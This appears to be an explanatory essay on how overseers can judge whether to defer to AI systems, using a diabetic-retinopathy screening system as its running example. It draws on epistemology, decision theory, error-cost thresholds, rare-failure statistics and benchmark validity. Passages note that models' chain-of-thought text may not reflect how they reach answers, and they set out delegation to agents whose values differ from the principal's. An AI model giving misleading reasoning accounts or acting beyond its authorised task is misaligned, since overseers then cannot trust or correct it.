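# Measuring whether an AI system should count as an expert in a domain

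## What it means to treat an AI system as an expert

AI systems now produce judgments in medicine, finance and engineering that the people who receive them often cannot check. The overseer is the person or body that decides when to accept such a judgment, and on what evidence, and answers for the result. Patients face the same difficulty with doctors, and jurors with expert witnesses, so philosophers had developed much of the vocabulary for this problem before it arose with AI.

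Should a primary care clinic rely on an AI system to determine which diabetic patients need to see an eye specialist? Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and regular screening prevents most of the resulting blindness. But eye specialists are scarce, and many patients never see one. The clinic could instead have a staff member photograph each patient's eyes and have an AI system read the photographs. It would then refer patients to a specialist or send them home based on the system's output, without an eye doctor looking at the pictures.

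American clinics have had this option since April 2018, when the Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. "Autonomous" here means only that no physician reviews the images at the point of care; the system decides whether to refer the patient, and the specialist makes the final diagnosis. The manufacturer also takes on the liability by contract, which the article calls exceptional. The practice is spreading to other specialties. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Berlin company had obtained EU clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them.

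*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) tested the eye system on 900 patients at primary care clinics, none with a history of retinopathy. It compared the system's output with a reference standard, meaning the best available determination of the right answer. Graders at a specialised reading centre in Wisconsin set that standard using wide-field stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, and they found more than mild disease in 198 patients. The system's sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 87.2%, so it missed about 25 of the 198. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly cleared, was 90.7%, so it flagged roughly one in eleven of the people who did not have the condition. Both figures beat the targets the investigators had set in advance (85% and 82.5%), although the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 81.8%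 to 91.2%, extends below its target.

The clinic will instead want to know how often a patient it sends home has the disease. If its patients resemble those in the trial, where 23.8% had the disease, then 238 out of 1,000 will have it. The system will miss about 30 of them and correctly clear about 691 of the other 762, so a patient it clears has about a 4% chance of being ill. If only one patient in ten had the disease, that chance would fall to about 1.5%. No trial can settle whether 4% is acceptable, because that depends on what would otherwise have happened to these patients, some of whom would not have been screened.

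Developers of general-purpose AI systems more often report results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which they use to compare systems. A benchmark also has a reference standard, usually an answer key, but developers can run it without recruiting patients.

### Competence, entitlement and authorisation

Deference means adopting a system's judgment on a question because the system made it, without independently working out the answer. The clinic defers when it sends a patient home based only on the system's output. A doctor who sees the output, then studies the photograph and reaches an independent conclusion, has not deferred, even if that conclusion matches the system's.

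People who ask whether an AI system "is an expert" tend to conflate three questions. The first is how competent the system is, meaning how often it is right and on which cases. The second is whether a given person is entitled to defer to it, which depends on what that person already knows and what evidence of the system's competence they have seen. The third is whether an institution should authorise its staff to defer to it as a rule. Any licensing of AI systems would be relevant to this third question.

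Whether a system is accurate, whether a person should defer to it, and whether an institution should adopt it are questions that can easily have different answers. If a system is highly accurate but nobody at a clinic has seen evidence of that, the staff aren't justified in deferring to it, even though its answers are usually right. A retina specialist may have no reason to defer to software that a family doctor would be foolish to ignore. An institution might turn down a competent system because nobody there would notice if its performance slipped, or accept a middling one because the alternative is no screening.

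### How a novice can pick out an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the standard account of what entitles someone to be called an expert. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) defines an expert as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them successfully to new questions. On this definition, an expert is a source that meets an absolute standard of competence in a domain, whoever is asking. If nearly everybody is badly wrong, a person who is slightly less wrong is still not an expert. Goldman concedes that the threshold is very vague.

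Goldman asks how a novice, while remaining a novice, can justifiably trust one supposed expert over another. The novice has no opinions of their own that they would rely on to check the experts' answers. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

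Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who cannot assess most of the premises. A novice can still notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not, which Goldman considers a reasonable but inconclusive sign of superior knowledge. Quickness and polish are weaker signs, since a well-coached witness can have both. Language models make the problem worse because many of them generate a chain of thought, intermediate text that reads like step-by-step reasoning, before the final answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite studies in which this text did not reflect how the model arrived at its output, and they argue that it leads users to credit a system with more competence than anyone has demonstrated. They warn in particular against generalising from success on a narrow task to a wider ability.

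Agreement among experts carries weight only so far as they are independent, and Goldman gives the mathematics. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, and the novice then learns that Y believes it as well. By Bayes' rule, Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by this ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is a disciple who always follows X, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so the agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X 80% of the time regardless of the truth. But if Y would agree 90% of the time when X is right and only 45% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right. Ten runs of one AI model are probably close to the disciple's case, and several models trained on much the same text may not be far from it. Credentials have a similar weakness, because on Goldman's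 account a certifying body vouches for people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the certifiers consider fundamental.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a survey of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The same concern applies to diagnostic software. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated another eye-screening system in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients, and several of them work for the company that makes it. Their results may well be right, but a clinic would still want someone else to replicate them.

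Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can check some answers even in a field they don't understand, because a question that is out of reach at one time can be easy at another. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. A novice who has learned no astronomy can still see that somebody who keeps getting such questions right in advance must have a way of knowing that others lack.

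The clinic's system is harder to check than an eclipse prediction, because nobody at the front desk can look at a retina and tell which diagnosis was right. The system has a track record only because graders in Wisconsin determined which eyes were diseased, so the clinic's confidence in the system depends on its confidence in the graders. But an overseer has one advantage over Goldman's novice, because an overseer can run an AI system on thousands of cases with known answers before relying on it, while a juror cannot collect an expert witness's past record. This advantage matters when weighing sceptical work such as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), which challenges the whole attempt to have laypeople adjudicate between experts.

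### Expert and authority

Being an expert is neither necessary nor sufficient for being worth deferring to. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. A is a recognised authority for a person S, in a domain, at a time and for a goal such as gaining true beliefs, if two conditions hold. The first is that S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach the goal. The second is that A has this ability because A is in a "substantially advanced epistemic position" relative to S. Put simply, an epistemic authority is a source that is substantially better placed than a given person to reach the truth in a domain.

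Someone is an authority only in relation to another person. A second-year medical student is an authority on the heart for most of their relatives but is not an expert. Two leading cardiologists are both experts, but neither need be an authority for the other. The eye system could be an authority for a family doctor who has never learned to read retinal photographs but not for the Wisconsin graders, even though its sensitivity is 87.2% in both cases. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* adds that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority, so identifying experts and knowing when to take their word are separate skills.

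Much of the disagreement over AI "expertise" is about whether high predictive accuracy amounts to expertise. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that it does not. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities of the knower, and hold that an expert must have a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and must exercise intellectual abilities that these systems do not show. In their view, a hybrid of a human and an AI system can be an expert if the person has successfully made the system their own. IBME's *New Publication*, a summary of the article, extends the conclusion about AI systems to large language models and allows AI only a weak authority in certain contexts.

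In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) disputes the argument that AI systems deserve the same trust as human experts because they are opaque in much the same way. The argument relies on the fact that laypeople trust experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Boisseau rejects the step that treats both as "black boxes" merely because they share some opacity. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also objects to the habit of presenting such systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses".

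Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the analogy. Its defenders claim only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. Majszak and Sartori add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other, and that AI may be a new case that fits both.

Some of this is a dispute about the word "expert". Grundmann, in an essay also titled *Experts*, describes definitions on which being an expert is just having the capacity to help laypeople cognitively. A sufficiently accurate system might meet such a definition without understanding anything. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests a way to avoid the dispute. Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which present systems probably lack, so Bell proposes modeling an AI system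 as if it were a human testifier, for the purpose of answering a particular question, without asserting that it is one. The same approach seems right for Goldman's five kinds of evidence, since an overseer can ask about a system's track record and its maker's interests without first settling what the system is.

The substantive part of the question, beyond the choice of words, is accountability. *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, by Koskinen, starts from the view that relationships of trust are possible only between agents who can be held accountable for what they do. AI applications are not such agents, so scientists who depend on opaque ones are depending on something that cannot be trusted in this sense, however accurate it is.

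### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that once a person has recognised an authority, the authority's view should replace the person's own reasons on the question. This position, called preemption, adapts an idea of Joseph Raz's and is the strongest answer to how far a person should follow an authority. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) describes preemption as the classical theory and notes that it has drawn steady criticism.

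The argument for preemption is about accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor on 70%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 34% of cases, and the system will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. If the doctor always follows the system, accuracy is 90%. If the doctor keeps their own opinion in half of the disagreements, picked at random, accuracy drops to 80%. The argument could fail, however, if the doctor can tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes, because they could then do better than 90%.

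Lange raises three objections and holds that each is stronger with AI. First, authorities can miss reasons that a layperson has, and an opaque system with an impressive record encourages users to assume that it has already taken everything into account. Second, people can become locked into a bad source. They may notice incoherence or hesitation in a human authority, but a system may give no such sign that it is failing. Third, a doctor who drops their own medical reasoning in favour of an unexplained output gives up their grounds without getting new ones.

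Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the output joins the user's other reasons and does not replace them. The user defers by default but withholds or revisits deference in four situations, which are easy to picture in the eye clinic:

- The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system. A patient with an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy would be such a case, because the trial enrolled nobody like that.
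- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, say with photographs from one particular camera.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. A patient may mention a sudden loss of vision, which no photograph records.

These four conditions are a sensible proposal for when a doctor's judgment should prevail over the system's, but they are demanding, as Lange admits. A user has to know roughly what an opaque system took into account before deciding that it missed something. A doctor who sees a haemorrhage in the photograph and weighs it alongside the output may be counting the same evidence twice. The condition about conflicting authorities will never apply in a clinic that no longer uses a second reader. A user who finds that none of the four conditions applies simply defers, so a moderate believer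 in preemption could accept most of the scheme. Other philosophers have tried to state formally when deferring to a source is better than deciding for oneself.

The broadest version of deference concerns AI systems that do not yet exist. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. An overseer who accepts this principle still has to establish that the particular system's beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones.

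### Whether reliability is enough

Everyone in these debates thinks an overseer needs evidence of reliability, but they disagree about what else is necessary, and so about what a clinic should pay for. Durán and Jongsma, whom Lange cites, hold that trust in AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and does not necessarily require transparency. A clinic that agreed would fund larger and more varied trials. If Ferrario and colleagues are right, the candidate for expertise is the clinician and the software together, so investigators should test clinicians working with the software rather than the software alone. This poses a difficulty for the eye clinic, where the person using the software may be a nurse who cannot interpret retinal images.

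Koskinen's argument raises the question of who is accountable for a missed case. The manufacturer's contract provides someone to sue, which is part of accountability but perhaps not the part that makes trust appropriate. Lange asks for sustained accuracy, a mechanism for continuing checks, and a way for users to detect when one of the four conditions holds. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify, though narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come close.

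## Stating what is certified and how reliable it must be

Lange's conditions for deference refer to the domain in which somebody has validated a system, so an overseer has to define that domain before testing anything. "Expert in medicine" is too vague. Suppose a system reads 95% of retinal photographs correctly and answers 60% of questions about drug doses correctly. Its accuracy "in medicine" could be anything between those figures, depending on how many questions of each kind the tester includes, and no result would disprove the claim of expertise. Licensing boards give people titles this broad, but they rely on assumptions about which human skills go together, and those assumptions may not hold for an AI system.

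### The form of a testable claim

For the eye clinic, a claim that somebody could test might read:

> In primary care clinics where a trained staff member takes retinal photographs, version 2.1 of the system decides which diabetic adults with no history of retinopathy to refer to an eye specialist. Its errors do less harm than those of a specialist reading the same photographs, if one missed case is as bad as ten needless referrals.

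The claim is specific enough for a study to show that it is false, because it states the system's version, the task, the population, the setting, the comparator and how serious each of the two kinds of error is relative to the other. Regulators call much of this the "intended use".

The version matters because an update can change how a system behaves. For a language model, the version should also cover the instructions and tools that the developer supplies with it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a related point about tests in which people try to provoke harmful output. The measured rate of harm can change even if the model stays the same, because it also depends on the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the testers have in mind and how they draw their sample.

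Defining the task can be hard. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) describes a pilot in Utah in which software from a company called Doctronic helps renew existing prescriptions, though a licensed practitioner still authorises every request. In April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Software might be almost perfect at reissuing valid prescriptions but fail badly if the task is to decide whether the patient should still be taking the drug, because a recent blood test may be a reason to stop.

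The comparator can matter even more, since some of the clinic's patients would otherwise get no screening at all.

### Why simple deference rules fail

Philosophers have also worked out what it would take to trust a source without any of these restrictions. The simplest rule, known as Reflection, is to adopt the expert's probability as one's own:

P(q | the expert's probability for q is x) = x

A person who follows this rule and learns that a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% will also put it at 70%. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why the rule fails for experts who doubt their own expertise.

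In the simplest case, there are two possibilities: either doctor A is the better diagnostician or doctor B is. An overseer wants to defer to the better one, whoever that is. A is 70% confident that A is better, while B is 40% confident that A is better. Now suppose the overseer learns that the better diagnostician's probability for "A is better" is 70%. Only A holds that opinion, so the overseer should be certain that A is better. Under Reflection, however, the overseer should be only 70% confident. The rule therefore contradicts the laws of probability, and it does so for any expert who might be unsure that they are the expert, which would rule out deferring to many sensible people.

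One repair, called New Reflection, is to adopt the opinion the expert would hold after learning that they are the expert. Doctor A, once told, would become certain too, and the contradiction disappears. But the repaired rule permits deference to people who are reliably wrong. Suppose that whichever doctor is the better diagnostician puts 80% on the other one being better. Either doctor would become certain of the truth on being told, so an overseer who starts at 50–50 satisfies New Reflection. Yet if the overseer lets the better diagnostician bet on who is better, that doctor will bet on the other one and lose every time.

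### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone's opinions means preferring to let them make one's decisions. They then look for the condition under which a person would rather delegate every possible decision than make any of them alone, assuming the expert would pursue that person's goals. They call the condition total trust:

E[X | the expert expects X to be at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

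E stands for expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. X can be anything with a numerical value, such as the number of years that a treatment adds to a patient's life. If an overseer totally trusts a doctor and learns that the doctor expects a treatment to add at least two years, the overseer must expect at least two years as well. The phrase "at least" allows for self-doubt in the expert. If the overseer learns that the better diagnostician's probability for "A is better" is 70% or more, the overseer becomes certain that A is better, which meets the condition because 100% is at least 70%.

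Their central theorem is that total trust is equivalent to preferring delegation in every decision problem, where "preferring" includes being indifferent. An example shows why preferring delegation in every problem requires total trust. Suppose total trust fails because the expert sometimes expects a treatment to add two years or more, but the overseer, on learning this, would expect only 1.8. Suppose also that the alternative is a sure gain of just under two years, close enough to two that the expert's estimate never falls between them. The expert picks the treatment only when the expert's estimate is at least two years, and in those cases the overseer would expect only 1.8. The overseer would do better to take the sure gain every time, so should not delegate this decision. Proving the other direction, that total trust guarantees a preference for delegating, takes a longer argument.

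It matters that X can be any quantity. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which a person trusts an expert's probabilities on every yes-or-no question, including conditional ones, but should still not delegate decisions to the expert. In a medical version of the case, an overseer gives three possible diseases probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A treatment gains 29 units of benefit if the patient has the first disease, but loses 3 if it is the second and 13 if it is the third, so the overseer expects it to lose 0.26 units. The expert might hold any of three sets of opinions, but would choose the treatment under all of them, because its expected gain would be 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6 units. An overseer could therefore be right to trust a system's probabilities on each diagnosis but wrong to let it choose treatments.

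The paper also proves that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) examines what happens when a single score summarises an expert's accuracy on all quantities together.

No test could establish total trust, because it covers every quantity. Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that most real deference is local. People defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. In practice, then, an overseer needs to know whether delegating one kind of decision to the system is better than making it without the system, and a claim about a stated task and population addresses that question.

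### When the system has different values or more options

So far we have assumed that the expert wants whatever the overseer wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It considers a principal, who decides whether to delegate, and an agent, which may be an AI system. The agent can differ from the principal in accuracy, values and reach (the options and problems it has access to).

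Herrmann and colleagues' main theorem says that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent whose values may differ only if, on learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the principal would rank actions as the agent does. They describe this requirement as near-perfect alignment. If there is some circumstance in which the principal would prefer action a and the agent would prefer b, we can construct a decision in which a and b have their usual effects in that circumstance and identical effects in every other. The agent chooses b, so the principal loses something in that circumstance and gains nothing elsewhere.

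The proof assumes that people can splice actions together like this without limit, and I think most of the result's force comes from that assumption. An institution that controls which decisions reach a system can withhold the awkward ones. The model also assumes that both parties perfectly maximise expected utility. The paper concedes that this is rarely true of neural networks, but argues that delegation would be even harder to justify with systems whose goals are opaque.

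Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who is badly underconfident. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The forecaster will say either 60% or 40%, and the principal is certain that it will rain if the forecaster says 60% and that it won't if the forecaster says 40%. Someone is about to offer the principal a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price the principal doesn't yet know. The principal has to decide whether to let the forecaster choose whether to take the bet.

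If the price is between 0.40 and 0.60, the forecaster buys the bet only when it is going to rain. At a price of 0.50, this gains 0.25 on average, whereas a principal who decides alone expects to gain nothing. At prices outside that range, the forecaster makes the same choice as the principal would alone. Delegating is therefore never worse than deciding alone and sometimes better, even though the principal thinks the forecaster's probabilities are wrong. They can still disagree about a particular bet, since after a forecast of 60% the principal would want to buy at a price of 0.90 and the forecaster would refuse.

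In that last case the principal would do better to hear the forecast and then decide. But the principal must then know how often events forecast at 60% happen, which usually takes a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Underconfidence can also be a reason not to delegate. In the economic model in *Confidence and Organizations* (2026), a principal never delegates to an extremely underconfident agent who is biased on average, though delegating to an extremely overconfident one can help. A very underconfident agent makes little use of its information, so the principal would accept the bias and gain little from that information. The rain forecaster has no bias and so is harmless.

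Differences in values can cancel out an informational advantage, as another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples shows. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it, because she expects to gain 2. Before choosing for her, Bob can learn one value that the box does not contain. If he shared her values, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, so his choices earn her only 1.92. She should therefore decide for herself, though she should let Bob decide if his information were somewhat better or their values differed somewhat less.

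An agent's reach, meaning the options it has access to, can matter more than its beliefs or values. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those and two better ones. Each faces a box drawn at random from their own set. Herrmann and colleagues score each person by expected losses from wrong decisions minus expected gains from right ones, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, entirely because of the extra boxes. Alice could pay Bob a modest fee and still come out ahead. Extra options can also worsen an agent's score, since some may be much worse than the ones it already had. Software that can only answer "refer" or "do not refer" has very little reach. A general assistant that can order tests and change prescriptions has a lot, so an overseer who authorises it for one task needs some way to keep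 it to that task.

### Choosing the bar from the costs of errors

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked in Tanner's article whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. No accuracy figure alone can answer them, because accuracy weights a missed case and a false alarm equally. In a population where 2% of patients are ill, software that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate.

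Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 86%, while a specialist has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, the system misses 8 ill patients and the specialist misses 15. Of the 900 healthy patients, the system wrongly flags 126 and the specialist 72. The system therefore avoids 7 misses but raises 54 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 54 ÷ 7, or about 7.7, times as bad as a false alarm.

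With the same system and the same specialist, the break-even point depends heavily on how common the disease is:

| Patients who are ill | Misses avoided per 1,000 | Extra false alarms per 1,000 | System is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 48 | 3.4 false alarms |
| 10% | 7 | 54 | 7.7 false alarms |
| 2% | 1.4 | 58.8 | 42 false alarms |

The break-even cost is the number of healthy patients per ill patient, multiplied by the gap in specificity and divided by the gap in sensitivity. At 10% prevalence that is 9 × 6 ÷ 7, or about 7.7. The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity don't change with prevalence, but they often do, since a clinic with fewer ill patients may also see milder disease.

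The specialist has higher plain accuracy in every row. At 10% prevalence, for example, the specialist classifies 91.3% of patients correctly and the system 86.6%. But if a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the clinic should choose the system.

People find it difficult to state directly how much worse one kind of error is than the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) derives this ratio from how probable a disease must be before a doctor should act. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A surgeon who chooses advanced surgery whenever the probability reaches 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times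 as bad as an unnecessary operation. At a threshold of 5%, the ratio is 19, a figure also given in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

Clinicians in different countries suggested thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 1.5. If opinions about the hypothetical disease were similarly spread, the break-even ratio of 7.7 would fall in the middle of the range, and two reasonable clinics could make opposite choices. At 2% prevalence, every ratio in the range would favour the specialist. An overseer should therefore try several ratios before working to settle on one, because sometimes the choice doesn't depend on which ratio is used.

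The same reasoning lets us compare a system with a much cruder policy. Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly flagged minus the share wrongly flagged, after weighting the second share by the relative harm of a false alarm. At the 10% threshold that weight is one ninth. Their data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX correctly flagged 414 of these and wrongly flagged 164 other women, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would score about 0.43. ADNEX is better, but by much less than its AUROC of 0.91 might suggest. That AUROC means ADNEX gives a random malignant tumour a higher probability of malignancy than a random benign one 91% of the time. Advanced surgery for everyone does fairly well at this weighting because almost half of these women had cancer.

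Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC is high enough by itself to make a model "useful". They also object to demands such as "at least 90% sensitivity", since meeting one might require very different thresholds and numbers of false alarms in different populations. This objection seems to count against trials with fixed targets, like that of the eye system, though investigators can commit to such targets before seeing any data. Fixed targets are defensible when they are derived from a stated prevalence and cost ratio, and the derivation should then be published with them.

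### Showing that a failure is rare

Some errors are so bad that an overseer will want to know that they almost never happen. Seeing none in many test cases is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the system never makes them.

If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

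(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. A higher failure rate would produce no failures in n cases less than 5% of the time. To bound a failure rate at 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure.

Drug regulators already rely on this "rule of 3" for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature back to 1975. The rule also limits what a small test of an AI system can establish. If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a test set that Kaur discusses, the result shows only that its rate of harmful responses is below about 0.57%. A trial with 900 patients, like the eye system's, could not show that any kind of failure is rarer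 than about 1 in 300. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that establishing a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

These figures are optimistic. A system that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. Even if its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the 1 in 10,000 allowed, it has a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. If exactly one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the tester needs about 47,000 cases for the same bound.

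Only cases in which the failure could occur count towards n. If the failure is missing a disease, those cases are the patients who have the disease. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 such patients, and if 2% of patients have the disease, the investigators have to examine 150,000 people to find them. The rule also applies separately to each subgroup. If a test on 30,000 patients finds no failures, and 300 of the patients belong to a minority, the test bounds the failure rate for that minority at only 1%.

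Cases are also not always independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers three trials in which children received repeated applications of a dental varnish and none had a harmful reaction to it. A child who tolerates the varnish once will probably tolerate it again, so repeat applications add less evidence than new children would. The strength of this effect could not be estimated from data with no reactions, so the paper gives the bound under three assumptions, from no correlation to complete correlation. Similarly, if the eye clinic's system tends to fail on both of a patient's eyes or neither, 30,000 photographs of 15,000 patients support a bound closer to 1 in 5,000.

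Testers also need to draw the cases at random from the population named in the claim. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that testers' existing cases often don't follow the distribution the system will meet in use, and that collecting enough labelled cases is slow. It recommends adding simulated cases, though the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

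When a system carries out long tasks, the tester must also decide what counts as a case. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per step allows nearly a 10% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) is about certifying the risk of a whole sequence. It draws on an old statistical method for rare events, which multiplies the probabilities of passing from one intermediate stage to the next. If a disaster requires three stages, and the system reaches each from the one before about one time in twenty, the overall probability is about 1 in 8,000. A tester can measure a one-in-twenty event with a few hundred trials, if they can start the system from each intermediate stage.

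Testers can also cut the number of cases by reducing what needs testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes programs for which engineers can prove that most inputs are safe, so they only have to sample the rest. Nobody has a comparable proof for a system that reads retinal photographs, but a clinic can get a similar effect by letting the system decide fewer cases. Suppose it handles only a tenth of patients alone and passes the others to a specialist. If it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the patients it handles alone, its unsupervised failures will affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients overall. Showing this takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, drawn from the kind it handles alone, instead of 30,000.

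Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Kaur measures a test result with no failures by how far it should shift the odds between two hypotheses, such as a 1% and a 0.5% rate of harmful output. In that case, 520 harmless responses cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the hypotheses are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter. But if a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt by that team cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 harmless responses in the 0.1% case. The attackers' two success rates are hard to know, however. If they would also succeed against 90% of acceptable models, their failure provides no evidence, however impressive their record, so the overseer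 needs to have tried the same attackers on systems already known to be safe and unsafe.

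## Choosing an examination and setting the pass mark

Once an overseer has written down a claim, an examination is usually the quickest way to test it. Suppose the eye clinic also wants a language model to answer nurses' questions about diabetes drugs. A trial with patients would take months, but a pharmacist could write 200 questions and an answer key in a few weeks, and the model could answer them in minutes. If it gets 170 right, or 85%, the clinic still has to work out how well that score predicts the model's accuracy on the questions nurses will really ask, and how high the score needed to be.

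### From a score to a decision

People who design exams for doctors often rely on the psychometrician Michael Kane's account of validity. On this account, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself, and whoever proposes that interpretation or use has to argue for it. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, compare exams with medical tests. The PSA blood test, for example, is a poor way to screen men for prostate cancer, partly because levels are often high in men without it, but it is useful for following patients after treatment.

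Kane's argument has four steps, and each can fail separately:

- Scoring: the mark for each answer reflects how good the answer was. This fails if the clinic's key gives a dose that a newer guideline has changed.
- Generalisation: the total reflects how the model would do on all the similar questions the pharmacist could have written. This fails if half of the 200 happen to be about one drug.
- Extrapolation: doing well on such questions reflects doing well at the work. This fails if nurses forget to mention a patient's kidney function, which the exam questions always supplied.
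- Decision: doing well at the work is a good enough reason to rely on the model. This fails if the model's few wrong answers are the dangerous ones.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the scheme to machine learning. Generalisation is the easiest step to support, since many questions drawn at random from one population are enough, provided they are independent of the model. Extrapolation requires evidence from other tests, which is often discouraging. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which computer-vision researchers competed for years. When another team rebuilt its test set by the same procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, although their ranking stayed the same. A stable ranking is enough for engineers who only want to know which model is better, but a pass mark is harder to defend because it depends on the score itself.

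An argument can fail even with good evidence for every step, because different people usually supply the evidence for different steps. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an example from legal research. A developer might show that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant texts. A law firm might show that its lawyers catch most errors in memos from a product that finds its own texts. Both studies are about "legal reasoning", but the developer's result doesn't support the firm's. The firm's study may be enough to justify using the product, in which case the developer's exam score has contributed nothing. Reynolds also mentions vendors who cited the design of their legal research tools to advertise them as free of hallucinations. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

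Benchmark developers often don't make this argument themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of validity. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from datasets that were easy to get. A convenient source can introduce unintended bias. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

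### The Angoff method

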